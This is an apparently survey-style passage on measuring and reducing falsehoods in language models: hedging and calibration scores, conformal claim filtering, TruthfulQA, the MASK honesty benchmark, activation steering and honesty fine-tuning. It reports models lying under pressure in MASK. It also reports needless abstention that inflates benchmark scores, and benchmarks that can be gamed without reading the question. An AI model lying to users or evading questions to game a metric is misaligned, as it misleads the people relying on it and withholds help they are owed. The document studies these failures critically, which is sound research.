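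Regression can't reliably control for length when two models' answer lengths barely overlap. DatologyAI wanted to compare its 4B model with Qwen3.5-4B, which writes out long chains of reasoning. The median answer was 3 tokens for DatologyAI's model and 626 for Qwen3.5-4B. Only 2.2% of Qwen3.5-4B's answers fell within the middle 80% of the DatologyAI model's answer lengths. A regression would still have produced an estimate, but it would have depended almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. DatologyAI required an overlap of at least 10%, so it left the pair out. Turning off Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning would shorten its answers and probably make them less accurate, but measuring that loss would require running the model that way.

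## Scoring hedged and vague answers

Two answers of the same length can differ greatly in how much they assert. Suppose a user asks when an architect was born, and a grader checks only whether the answer is true. The table shows how the grader would score four answers under each of two possible birth dates.

| Answer | Born 12 March 1931 | Born 2 May 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| "12 March 1931" | true | false |
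| "possibly 1931" | true | depends on the grader |
| "in the early 1930s" | true | true |
| "in the twentieth century" | true | true |

If the first date is right, all four answers get full marks, even though one names a single day and another covers more than 36,000 days. If the second date is right, only the vague answers are sure to pass. The hedged answer is harder to grade. A grader that ignores "possibly" will mark 1931 as false, but one that takes the word literally will find no false statement.

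### Credit for specific answers

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposed GRANOLA QA, which grades each response against a list of correct answers ordered from most to least specific. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. A response counts as accurate if it matches any answer on the list. A separate informativeness score gives exp(−λ(i − 1)) for matching the i-th answer, so a larger λ penalizes vague answers more. With λ = 0.5, the town scores 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both score 0.

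Accuracy favours the vaguest answer, while informativeness, like other scores that don't penalise errors, rewards guessing. Reporting both scores helps to expose these weaknesses.

The dataset has 12,452 questions. Yona and colleagues started from an existing question set, looked up short descriptions of the people and things involved, and had a language model write the coarser answers. When they checked 124 questions by hand, all the answers were correct, but about 6% of the examples included an answer that required no knowledge of the subject, such as "a music label" for a question about a singer's label.

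With ordinary generation, two versions of Google's PaLM 2 gained only about 5 points of accuracy when coarser answers counted, because they nearly always gave specific answers, right or wrong. The gain was close to 20 points with DRAG, a method that samples several answers and has a language model state what they have in common. For example, ChatGPT gave three different birthdays for the economist Mark Bils, all wrong but all in the correct year, 1958.

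DRAG also kept more information than abstention. On the smaller PaLM 2, both approaches cut wrong answers from 50% of questions to 35–37%. But abstention left up to 20% of questions unanswered, while DRAG left 7% unanswered and gave coarse but correct answers to about 20%.

Accuracy also no longer fell for obscure subjects once coarse answers counted as correct. Yona and colleagues conclude that models know rough facts about such subjects, but they acknowledge that coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, a model may guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name.

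### Measuring how much a date tells the reader

The steps on a GRANOLA list aren't equal. Going from a day to a year widens the answer 365 times, while going from a year to a decade widens it only 10 times. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, therefore score a correct date by its width w in years:

score = log(1000/w)/log(365,000).

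A correct answer scores 1 if it gives the exact day and 0 if it gives only the millennium. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level of precision, and declining to answer scores 0. The last column of the table is calculated from these scores.

| Answer | Score if right | Confidence needed to beat declining |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 50% |
| Year | 0.54 | 65% |
| Decade | 0.36 | 74% |
| Century | 0.18 | 85% |

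A vague answer scores lower than a precise one, so a model needs higher confidence in it to justify giving it. By the same calculation, a model with 100% confidence in the year should give the day only if its confidence in the day is at least 77%.

Ellinger and Groh trained four open models to choose for themselves how specific to be. Each model answered every training question 20 times. The training target for each question was the most specific value that at least 16 of the answers shared, or "I don't know" if the answers had too little in common.

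The control cut all the untrained model's dates to one fixed level of precision, such as the year, using whichever level scored best on the test itself. A method that only makes every answer equally vague can't beat this control. The table gives accuracy on dates, followed by the average score multiplied by 100.

| Model | Untrained | Best fixed level | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8%, −73.5 | 87.1%, 3.4 | 56.0%, 3.5 |
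| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4%, −23.8 | 74.5%, 15.0 | 69.5%, 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0%, 20.0 | 84.0%, 29.3 | 70.1%, 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0%, −2.6 | 83.3%, 29.9 | 62.6%, 15.5 |

A grader that checked only truth would score the fixed level above training for every model. LFM2.5's fixed level was the century, which made 87% of its dates correct but was worth little more than declining every question. On the information score, training clearly beat the fixed level for Ministral and Qwen, tied with it for LFM2.5 and lost to it for Gemma. Training could also change the answers and how often the models declined, so these gains may not come only from choosing the right level.

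Answers without a natural scale are harder to compare. Two people judging which of two answers was more specific agreed on only 68% of 200 pairs. The ranking rule also affects the result. Ellinger and Groh ranked correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above errors, and used specificity only to decide between two correct answers. Under that rule, generic replies such as "an author" won more comparisons than they lost against every model, trained or untrained.

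### Comparing hedges with the model's own doubt

None of these scores gives "possibly 1931" a different mark from "1931". Testing the hedge requires a measure of how unsure the model is. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, get one by asking the same question 20 more times. The model's confidence in a claim is the share of new answers that don't contradict it. A judge model then rates the claim's decisiveness, meaning how likely a reader would think it was from the wording alone. The faithfulness of a response is

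1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims.

If 12 of the 20 new answers are compatible with 1931, confidence is 0.6. A flat "1931" has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.6. If the judge rates the decisiveness of "possibly 1931" at 0.5, that answer's faithfulness is 0.9. The overall score gives equal weight to low, middle and high confidence, so a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

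Versions of GPT and Gemini from that time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when simply asked to answer. Telling them to hedge when unsure helped a little, and the best result was 0.70. The models often hedged answers that they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent answers as fact.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in 16 models on 10 datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a special instruction, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of five prompts for each dataset. Choosing the prompt after seeing the results somewhat inflates even those higher figures. Prompts that had the models reflect on their own confidence did better, improving faithfulness by up to 61%.

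*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its own sampled answers, with hedges added according to how much those answers vary. The method is designed to leave the underlying answers unchanged, which makes it easier to attribute a gain to better hedging. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead rewrites the hedge after the model has answered, and reports better results than prompting. The quality of its hedges is limited by the quality of the confidence estimate used to choose them.

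However, a model that gives the same wrong year 20 times without hedging gets a perfect faithfulness score. Readers who want to know which answers to trust also need to compare them with the facts.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* compares stated confidence with correctness. It is the average of (p − o)² over all answers, where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

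To see what the score rewards, group the answers by stated probability. Let group k contain a share w_k of the answers, with stated probability p_k and actual accuracy a_k, and let a be the overall accuracy. Then

Brier score = Σ w_k(p_k − a_k)² − Σ w_k(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if answers given as "70% sure" are right 70% of the time. The second is resolution, which grows as the groups differ more in accuracy. The last term is the base uncertainty, which depends only on how often the model is right.

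Suppose four models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| What the model says | Calibration error | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "100% sure" of everything | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| "60% sure" of everything | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| "90% sure" of 50 answers (45 right), "30% sure" of 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| The same two groups, but "100% sure" and "60% sure" | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

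The model that says "60% sure" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help the reader find the 40 wrong answers. The last model overstates its confidence in both groups, yet it is more useful because its hedges separate better answers from worse ones. A calibration score alone would rank it below the first model.

The total Brier score can also mislead, because it improves when a model knows more. A model that gets 90 of 100 answers right and says "90% sure" every time scores 0.09, better than any in the table, though its hedges are equally uninformative. A lower Brier score without the resolution therefore doesn't show that a model has become better at hedging.

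### Comparing hedges with the facts

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested the hedges that models add without being asked. Five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered 142 factual questions. Each question also had a version with a key detail removed, so "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

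Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging gave some indication that an answer was wrong. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. Using the wording to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

These rates imply that the models hedged about 17% of their answers. If a reader discarded all of those, the error rate would fall only from about 44% to 40%. In the Brier split, knowing whether an answer is hedged gives a resolution of about 0.008, which is 3% of the base uncertainty of 0.247, compared with 38% for the well-sorted model in the table above.

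Removing the key detail from the questions made the models less accurate. They asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of those wrong answers, compared with 22.3% for the complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed.

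The instructions asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. The wording was also hard to judge. The two raters agreed only moderately at first and rescored the hedges after rereading the definitions. The results still describe what a user would see from these models under an ordinary prompt.

### Guaranteeing an error rate by removing claims

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set a limit on errors in advance and remove as much of a response as the limit requires. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate α, such as 20%. The method then has five steps:

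1. Collect responses to n sample questions, split them into claims and have people mark which are correct.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, for example by counting how many of five other responses also contain it.
3. For each response, find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim.
4. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
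5. Delete claims that score below this threshold from all new responses.

With 50 sample questions and α at 20%, the fourth step picks the 41st threshold. A new response also has its own lowest safe threshold. If its question comes from the same source as the others, that threshold is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions in the ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the 41st is 41/51, or just over 80%. At least 80% of filtered responses should therefore contain no false claims.

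How many claims have to be removed depends on the task. Removing roughly half the claims from GPT-4's biographies raised the share of responses without a false claim from about 25% to 80%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, removing about a quarter of the claims raised that share from around 75% to around 90%. On maths problems, removing only about 10% produced a similar gain. These results come from 50 questions per dataset.

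In one example, GPT-4 listed four people called John Estes. The filtered response kept only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, along with his years of birth and death.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Like any threshold fixed in advance, this one is reliable only if new questions resemble the sample questions. Even then, the 80% is an average over all questions, so it could combine 95% on one topic with 65% on another. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that provides guarantees for separate groups of prompts.

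The figure is also an average over possible sets of sample questions. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions into halves, one for choosing the threshold and one for testing it, the share of fully correct responses had a standard deviation of about 9 points across splits. A larger sample would reduce that variation.

*IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, counts an empty response as correct, as Rehman and Yeh's filter did. It limits the average share of false claims, and that share counts as zero when no claims remain.

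Even random confidence scores satisfy the guarantee, because the threshold rises until enough text is removed. Meeting the target is therefore no evidence that a system can recognise its errors. To measure this ability, researchers need to compare how much correct content two systems keep at the same target.

Several later methods try to keep more of the response. Deleting one step of a proof can leave the next step without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) maps which claims depend on which and filters them together. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) favours whole responses with high confidence scores instead of cutting claims afterwards. It reports more useful output than filtering gives at the same target, especially when claims depend on one another.

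### Making claims vaguer instead

A model can also replace a doubtful claim with a broader one. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) samples many answers to a question, groups those that agree and builds a set that starts with the most common answer and widens to include others. If the samples for the date of Brexit are 2020, 2019 and 2016, the set might begin with 2020 and then add 2019. A language model writes a claim that covers the chosen set, and a calibration step determines how wide the set must be to meet the error target.

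Jiang and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model using this approach was more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Their grader didn't penalise general answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model had more factual knowledge. A fair test would let GPT-4o give equally general answers or compare the two at the same level of detail.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measures both errors and the information retained. Across five models and two sets of long answers, replacing uncertain claims with vaguer ones gave a better trade-off between the two than seven alternatives.

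*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the vaguer claims add. GPT-5.4's answers to the LongFact prompts contained 11,705 claims, and 92.30% of them were supported.

| Method | Claims left | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 11,705 | 92.30% |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.77% |
| Keep, make vaguer or delete | 11,085 | 98.65% |

Huang and colleagues count a vaguer claim as 0.6 of a specific one. With that weight, their figure of 93.8% for retained detail implies that about 260 claims were kept in a vaguer form, or roughly three in ten of the 882 that deletion alone removed. Keeping them also left about 16 more unsupported claims than deletion alone. Most of the gain in precision came from deletion, and the vaguer claims recovered some of the lost detail. Huang and colleagues choose the thresholds cautiously, but their method doesn't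 offer the full statistical guarantee.

### How hedges help readers

Withholding doubtful answers discards correct ones too. If a well-calibrated model is 60% sure of each answer in a group, withholding them all discards more correct answers than wrong ones. Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that giving such answers with an appropriate hedge avoids this loss.

The third model in the Brier table shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reader has time to check 50 of its 100 answers. Checking the 50 marked "30% sure" would catch 35 errors and miss 5. If every answer said "60% sure", the reader would have to pick 50 at random and would catch about 20 errors and miss about 20. Both models gave the same number of correct answers, so the difference comes entirely from how their stated confidence varies across answers.

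One objection is that people prefer decisive answers and may see constant hedging as incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can express doubt about a single date or line of code without qualifying everything around it. In Liu and colleagues' study, human judges 83% of the time preferred responses with more faithful hedges to those produced by a simple instruction to express uncertainty, though this preference doesn't show that the hedges led to better decisions.

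Some evidence suggests that hedges can also improve people's decisions. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues as suggesting that hedges in ordinary language can reduce overreliance on a model. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which expressions of uncertainty made people more cautious and made people working with AI more accurate. But readers interpret words such as "likely" differently, so even a faithful hedge may mislead some of them.

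Relying less on a model helps only if people reject more of its wrong answers than its right ones. An experiment could test this by showing people the same answers with hedges placed according to the model's confidence, with the same hedges placed at random, and with no hedges. If readers did no better with the confidence-based hedges than with the random ones, the hedges would only be making them more cautious.

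## Honesty prompts, steering and training

An *honesty intervention* is a prompt, a training method or a change to a model's internal activity that aims to make the model state fewer falsehoods. It may bring the model's statements closer to its existing beliefs, or it may only lead the model to make fewer claims. Either effect can reduce falsehoods without adding to the model's knowledge.

### Honesty and accuracy

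A model is honest if its statements match its beliefs, and accurate if its beliefs are correct. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately, using 1,500 examples that each concern a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

The researchers first give the model a reason to misstate a fact, for example by having it write a press statement for someone who would prefer another figure. They then ask about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. Consistent neutral answers count as the model's belief. A reply under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and the belief counts as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts.

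A model that says the poverty rate is 11% when asked neutrally but 4% under pressure is dishonest, and making it honest changes only what it says under pressure. A model that says 4% in both settings is honest but inaccurate. Making a model honest can also add false statements, because a model that is wrong about a yes-or-no fact gives the correct answer when it lies.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no clear belief | Accuracy of beliefs |
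|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7% | 33.4% | 38.9% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

The two Claude models were almost equally accurate, but the newer one was honest far more often. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with MASK's honesty score (−0.60).

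That honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model gets full credit for evading the question or having no clear belief. This is why Llama 3.2 1B scores higher (86.9%) than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (73.4%). If we count only honest answers and lies, Claude was honest 64% of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 51%. Llama 3.1 405B lied 35 percentage points less often than Grok 2 but gave honest answers only 7 points more often. When Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no clear belief, while still giving evasions full credit, the score's negative correlation with compute weakened but didn't disappear.

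### TruthfulQA and "I have no comment"

Much of the research on honesty interventions relies on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions that some people would answer with a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "I have no comment" would score 100% for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also graded whether each answer was informative.

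The best model in TruthfulQA, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Another 37% of its answers avoided falsehood but gave no useful information. A human participant scored 94% for truth and 87% for truth and informativeness together.

Many later papers multiply the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones instead of counting the answers that are both. The product can be much too high. GPT-3's answers were informative 63% of the time (21% true and 42% false), so its product would be 37%, although only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A model that gave false answers to half the questions and "no comment" to the rest would score 25% without giving any answers that were both true and informative.

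The original multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA had a different weakness, because it listed one correct answer with four or five wrong ones that were often paraphrases of each other. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-option version in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. Models scored about the same on both versions, so the flaw probably hadn't inflated past scores much.

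The two-option version still gives clues to which answer is true. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit from September 2026, predicted which answers were true with 68.9% accuracy from six features of their wording, again without the questions. For example, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. The audit offers a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 pairs, which largely preserves the ranking of models.

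The meaning of a TruthfulQA score has also changed. In 2021 the largest models were usually the least truthful, because they had learned human misconceptions better. Now the most capable models often score highest, so a good score partly reflects general ability. Researchers still use the test and sometimes call the result honesty. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) measures honesty by multiplying truth by informativeness, without checking what the model believes.

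### Prompts that ask for caution

Lin and colleagues found that changing GPT-3's prompt had a large effect on how often its answers were true, but not on how often they were both true and informative. This suggests that the prompts changed how often GPT-3 evaded a question but did little to replace its misconceptions with facts.

Ren and colleagues prompted two Llama 2 models to be "honest and truthful". MASK's honesty score rose by 12.2 points for the 7B model and 8.8 points for the 13B model. Without the prompt, the 7B model had lied in 21.5% of the examples, so the prompt seems to have removed more than half of its lies. The score doesn't distinguish honest answers from evasions, so these results can't show which replaced the lies.

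Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, use measures that keep useful and needless abstention apart. They compare a model's replies to the same questions before and after an intervention:

- *Prudence* covers the questions that the model didn't answer correctly before or after. It is the share of these that the model declines after the intervention.
- *Over-conservativeness* is the share of questions the model originally got right that it now declines.

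Their honesty score is the average of prudence and (100% − over-conservativeness). In the earlier example of abstention training, the model withheld 40 of its 60 wrong answers, corrected 5 and left 15 wrong, which gives a prudence of 40/55, or 73%. It also withheld 10 of its 40 right answers, an over-conservativeness of 25%. Its honesty score is therefore 74%.

A model that declines a random share x of the questions has a prudence of x and an over-conservativeness of x, so it scores 50% whatever x is, even if it declines everything or nothing. A score above 50% is therefore evidence of more than caution.

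Yang and colleagues told Llama 2 Chat 13B that it could apologise and decline if it didn't know the answer. On TriviaQA, prudence rose from 0% to 33.8% and over-conservativeness from 0% to 12.5%, for an honesty score of 60.6%. The model declined selectively, since about half the questions it declined were ones it had been getting wrong, compared with 26% if it had declined at random.

The prompt also lowered accuracy over all questions from 73.7% to 64.7%. Declining 12.5% of the questions the model had been getting right would lower accuracy by 9.2 points, almost exactly the 9-point drop that Yang and colleagues measured. There is no sign that the prompt improved the answers themselves.

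### Steering internal activity

*Steering* changes the numbers inside a model while it writes, without retraining it. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) recorded the output of each attention head as a model processed true and false answers from TruthfulQA. They trained a simple classifier on each head's output and selected the 48 heads that best separated true answers from false ones. While the model wrote, they shifted each selected head's output in the direction from its average on false answers to its average on true ones.

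For Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, steering raised the share of true answers from 55.6% to 88.6% and the product of truth and informativeness from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the product by the truth score puts informativeness at about 93% before steering and 84% after, so Vicuna did become more evasive. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from at most 55.6% to at least 72%, and evasion can't account for that rise. Alpaca, a similar model, went from 32.7% true to 66.6% with almost no loss of informativeness.

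As Li and colleagues increased the strength of the shift, the models said "I have no comment" more often, and the product rose and then fell. Prompting LLaMA-7B with example answers from TruthfulQA gave about the same truth score as steering (49.5% versus 49.1%) but a higher product (49.5% versus 43.5%).

Li and colleagues also tested the steered LLaMA-7B on questions unlike those in TruthfulQA. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. In choices between a correct answer and a plausible false one, it rose from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, though the latter is still about what guessing would give. The model couldn't decline to answer in any of these tests, so caution doesn't explain the gains. Steering made Vicuna, which had the highest scores on TruthfulQA, worse at predicting ordinary web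 text, roughly halving the probability it gave to the actual next token.

The main result is harder to interpret because the wording of TruthfulQA's answers gives clues to which are true. Researchers compute the steering direction from these answers, so it may partly encode a habit of denying things, which is often correct on questions about misconceptions. *Judging by the Cover* shows that such shortcuts are easy to learn. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B and trained on TruthfulQA scored 26.7% on new questions where the false answers were written in the style of true ones. Training on the cleaned pairs raised the score to 45.0%.

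In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared inference-time intervention (ITI) with their own method on six newer models. Their method groups similar activity and chooses a direction to suit each input. The table shows three of the models. The last column appears to count the answers that were both true and informative, rather than multiply the two averages, because for several models it is well below their product.

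| Model | Steering | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 89.1% | 79.2% | 68.9% |
| | ITI | 94.9% | 72.4% | 68.1% |
| | IDEEA | 92.9% | 88.4% | 81.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 93.7% | 63.0% | 56.7% |
| | ITI | 95.7% | 54.9% | 50.9% |
| | IDEEA | 92.9% | 84.8% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 85.3% | 73.2% | 58.5% |
| | ITI | 86.1% | 90.9% | 77.0% |
| | IDEEA | 86.3% | 88.6% | 74.9% |

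On the two Llama models, ITI's higher truth score reflects caution, because false answers became less common but useful answers did not become more common. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a rising refusal rate in Llama 2, but refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% in their own figures, while other uninformative answers rose from under 1% to about 14%.

On Gemma 2 9B, ITI had the opposite effect: truth barely changed, while informative answers rose by 18 points. IDEEA had a similar effect on Llama 2, where useful answers rose by 22 points and false ones rose slightly. These models had been avoiding many questions they could answer correctly, and steering made them less evasive. This helps users, but it doesn't show that the models know more. Wang and colleagues' other tests covered social behaviour, political opinions and toxicity, none of which measures knowledge.

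Other recent evidence is similarly mixed. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that its method raised the product by about 17% on Llama 3 8B and kept informativeness above 96%, so few answers could have been evasive. A rival method raised the product by 13% but reduced informativeness. *WAQS* (2026) also reports gains on the product, which it uses to penalise evasive answers.

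Neither figure measures the effect on other abilities. *Steering by Influence* (2026) did measure this. One of its two methods often produced high truthfulness scores along with a large loss on MMLU and in the prediction of ordinary text, while the other largely avoided the loss. Not steering the model's first and last layers also protected its general ability, but weakened the steering.

Steering can also change caution alone. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) identified a direction in Gemma 4 linked to how confident the model says it is. Pushing the model's activity towards low confidence made it abstain more often. A control for truthfulness steering could therefore push the same model towards low confidence until it abstains as often as it does under truthfulness steering, then compare the remaining answers from each.

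MASK could in principle show whether steering makes a model more honest. Ren and colleagues trained small adapters to move a model's internal activity towards the pattern it has when told to be honest. The honesty score rose by 6.6 points for Llama 2 7B and 13.1 points for Llama 2 13B but, as with their prompt, the models may have become more evasive rather than more honest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) also tests steering on MASK, and there too the figure to look for is the share of explicitly honest answers.

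### Honesty fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat 13B to decline questions it didn't know the answer to, as R-Tuning and TruthRL do. They drew ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions and used the share that were right to estimate whether the model knew the answer. The simplest method trained the model to give a correct answer if at least one of the ten was right, and to decline with an apology otherwise. The "stated confidence" method added a phrase such as "I'm absolutely certain that" to the answers it kept. The "all samples" method trained on all ten answers, with an apology in place of each wrong one.

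| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 73.7% |
| Caution prompt | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| Simplest training | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| Stated confidence, in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| All samples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% | 68.9% |

The first two training methods caught more errors than the caution prompt and withheld fewer right answers, so they did more than add caution. None of the methods raised accuracy above the untreated model's, which suggests that the first two made the model better at choosing what to decline.

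The stated-confidence result is less clear. The model declined 10.7% of the questions it used to get right, which should have lowered its accuracy by about 8 points, but accuracy fell by less than half a point. Training may have corrected other answers, or some replies may have expressed ignorance but still given the right answer, which Yang and colleagues' accuracy measure counts as correct. The published totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

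The highest honesty score isn't necessarily the best result for a user. Switching from stated confidence to all samples makes the model withhold at most 2.3 more wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 3.8 more right ones. The honesty score still rises because it gives equal weight to the group of questions the model got wrong and the group it got right, even though the second group was nearly three times as large.

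Yang and colleagues then tested the models on two sets of 1,000 questions. One set asked about scientific papers from 2023, which the model couldn't know, and the other about facts it almost certainly knew. With the caution prompt, the model declined 28.9% of the first set and 1.5% of the second. After stated-confidence training, it declined 79.9% and 3.6%. If the training had only made the model more cautious, the gap between the two sets would not be so wide.

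Training hardly changed helpfulness on ordinary requests such as summaries and creative writing. GPT-4 rated the untreated model 8.62 out of 10, the stated-confidence model 8.61 and the all-samples model 8.56. But no test used the ten sampled answers that supplied the training labels to filter the untreated model's answers instead, so it is unclear whether training was necessary.

### A test that rewards refusing everything

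*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combines an instruction to abstain when evidence is lacking with an automatic gate. The gate adds three signals, each between 0 and 1: how well three sampled answers agree, how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded, and what share of its words appear in the supplied text. It blocks any answer with a total below 1.35. The combined system abstains if either the model abstains or the gate blocks the answer.

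The larger test used 100 TruthfulQA questions with no supplied text. Hintsanen defined abstention as the correct response to all of them, so even a true answer counted as a hallucination. The combined system abstained on 98% to 100% of the questions, while GPT-3.5 Turbo with the instruction alone abstained on only 62%. But a program that always declined would have scored 100%, so the test shows that the gate blocks answers, not whether it blocks the right ones. The lack of supplied text also made abstention more likely, because the gate's third signal was then always zero and the other two had to reach 1.35 out of a possible 2 for an answer to pass.

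A separate test of 50 items included 10 answerable questions. Always declining would have scored 80%, and the gate alone scored between 76% and 82% on the three models. The combined system scored 96% to 98%, but with it GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each needlessly declined one of the 10 answerable questions. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Most of the combined system's success came from the instruction. On both GPT-4o models, the instruction alone scored 98%, the same as the combined system. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding the gate raised the score from 94% to 96%, a difference of one item. The combined system uses about 22 model calls per question.

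## Testing whether answers depend on the evidence

A model's precision can rise even if it makes no more use of the document or picture it is given. Suppose the model that reports a sink in every kitchen photograph also reports a bowl of fruit in each one. If 95 of 100 photographs show a sink and 40 show fruit, its precision is 67.5%. Training it to stop mentioning fruit raises its precision to 95%, but its answers still don't depend on the picture.

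The direct test is to change the evidence, keep the question the same, and see whether the answer changes as it should. Removing the evidence should make a model decline, at least if the prompt includes an instruction to rely on it. Replacing the evidence with a false version should change the answer to match, or make the model decline if it can detect the falsehood. Adding the answer to evidence that lacked it should make the model stop declining. General caution doesn't help a model pass. If it declines 60% of questions both with and without the evidence, the evidence has no effect on how often it declines.

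### Removing or falsifying a document

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three language models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters the same questions with different sets of retrieved passages. In one set, the passages supported the right answer. In another, all five passages were on related topics, but none contained the answer. In a third, Setiawan replaced the answer in a supporting passage with a false one. For example, a passage about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You" named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. The other four passages didn't contain the answer, so nothing contradicted the false one.

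The prompt included an instruction to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. The models answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was removed, but 41.6% on average when given the false passage. That rate ranged from 13.6% for Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. Of the answers given with the false passage, 63% repeated the planted name or value and 3% were true.

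Setiawan counts every answer to a falsified passage as a failure, even a true one. That is a demanding standard, because the prompt also told the models to use only the passages, and without any passages they got just 12% of these questions right. A model that answers "Anne Archer" has followed its evidence, so its answer is grounded but false. The models were good at noticing when an answer was missing, but they rarely rejected a wrong answer in the passages.

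Two of the methods in the study check the passages against the model's memory by having the model also answer the question without them. The first withholds the original answer if a confident answer from memory disagrees with it. The second withholds it if a separate program finds that any passage contradicts the answer from memory.

To measure how often this caution makes a model decline questions it could answer, Setiawan took the questions each model got right with supporting passages and the ordinary abstention prompt. The *false abstention cost* is the share of these questions that the model declines under another method. It is similar to Yang and colleagues' over-conservativeness measure.

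| Method | Answered, false passage | Answered, supporting passages | False abstention cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Told to abstain if information is missing | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
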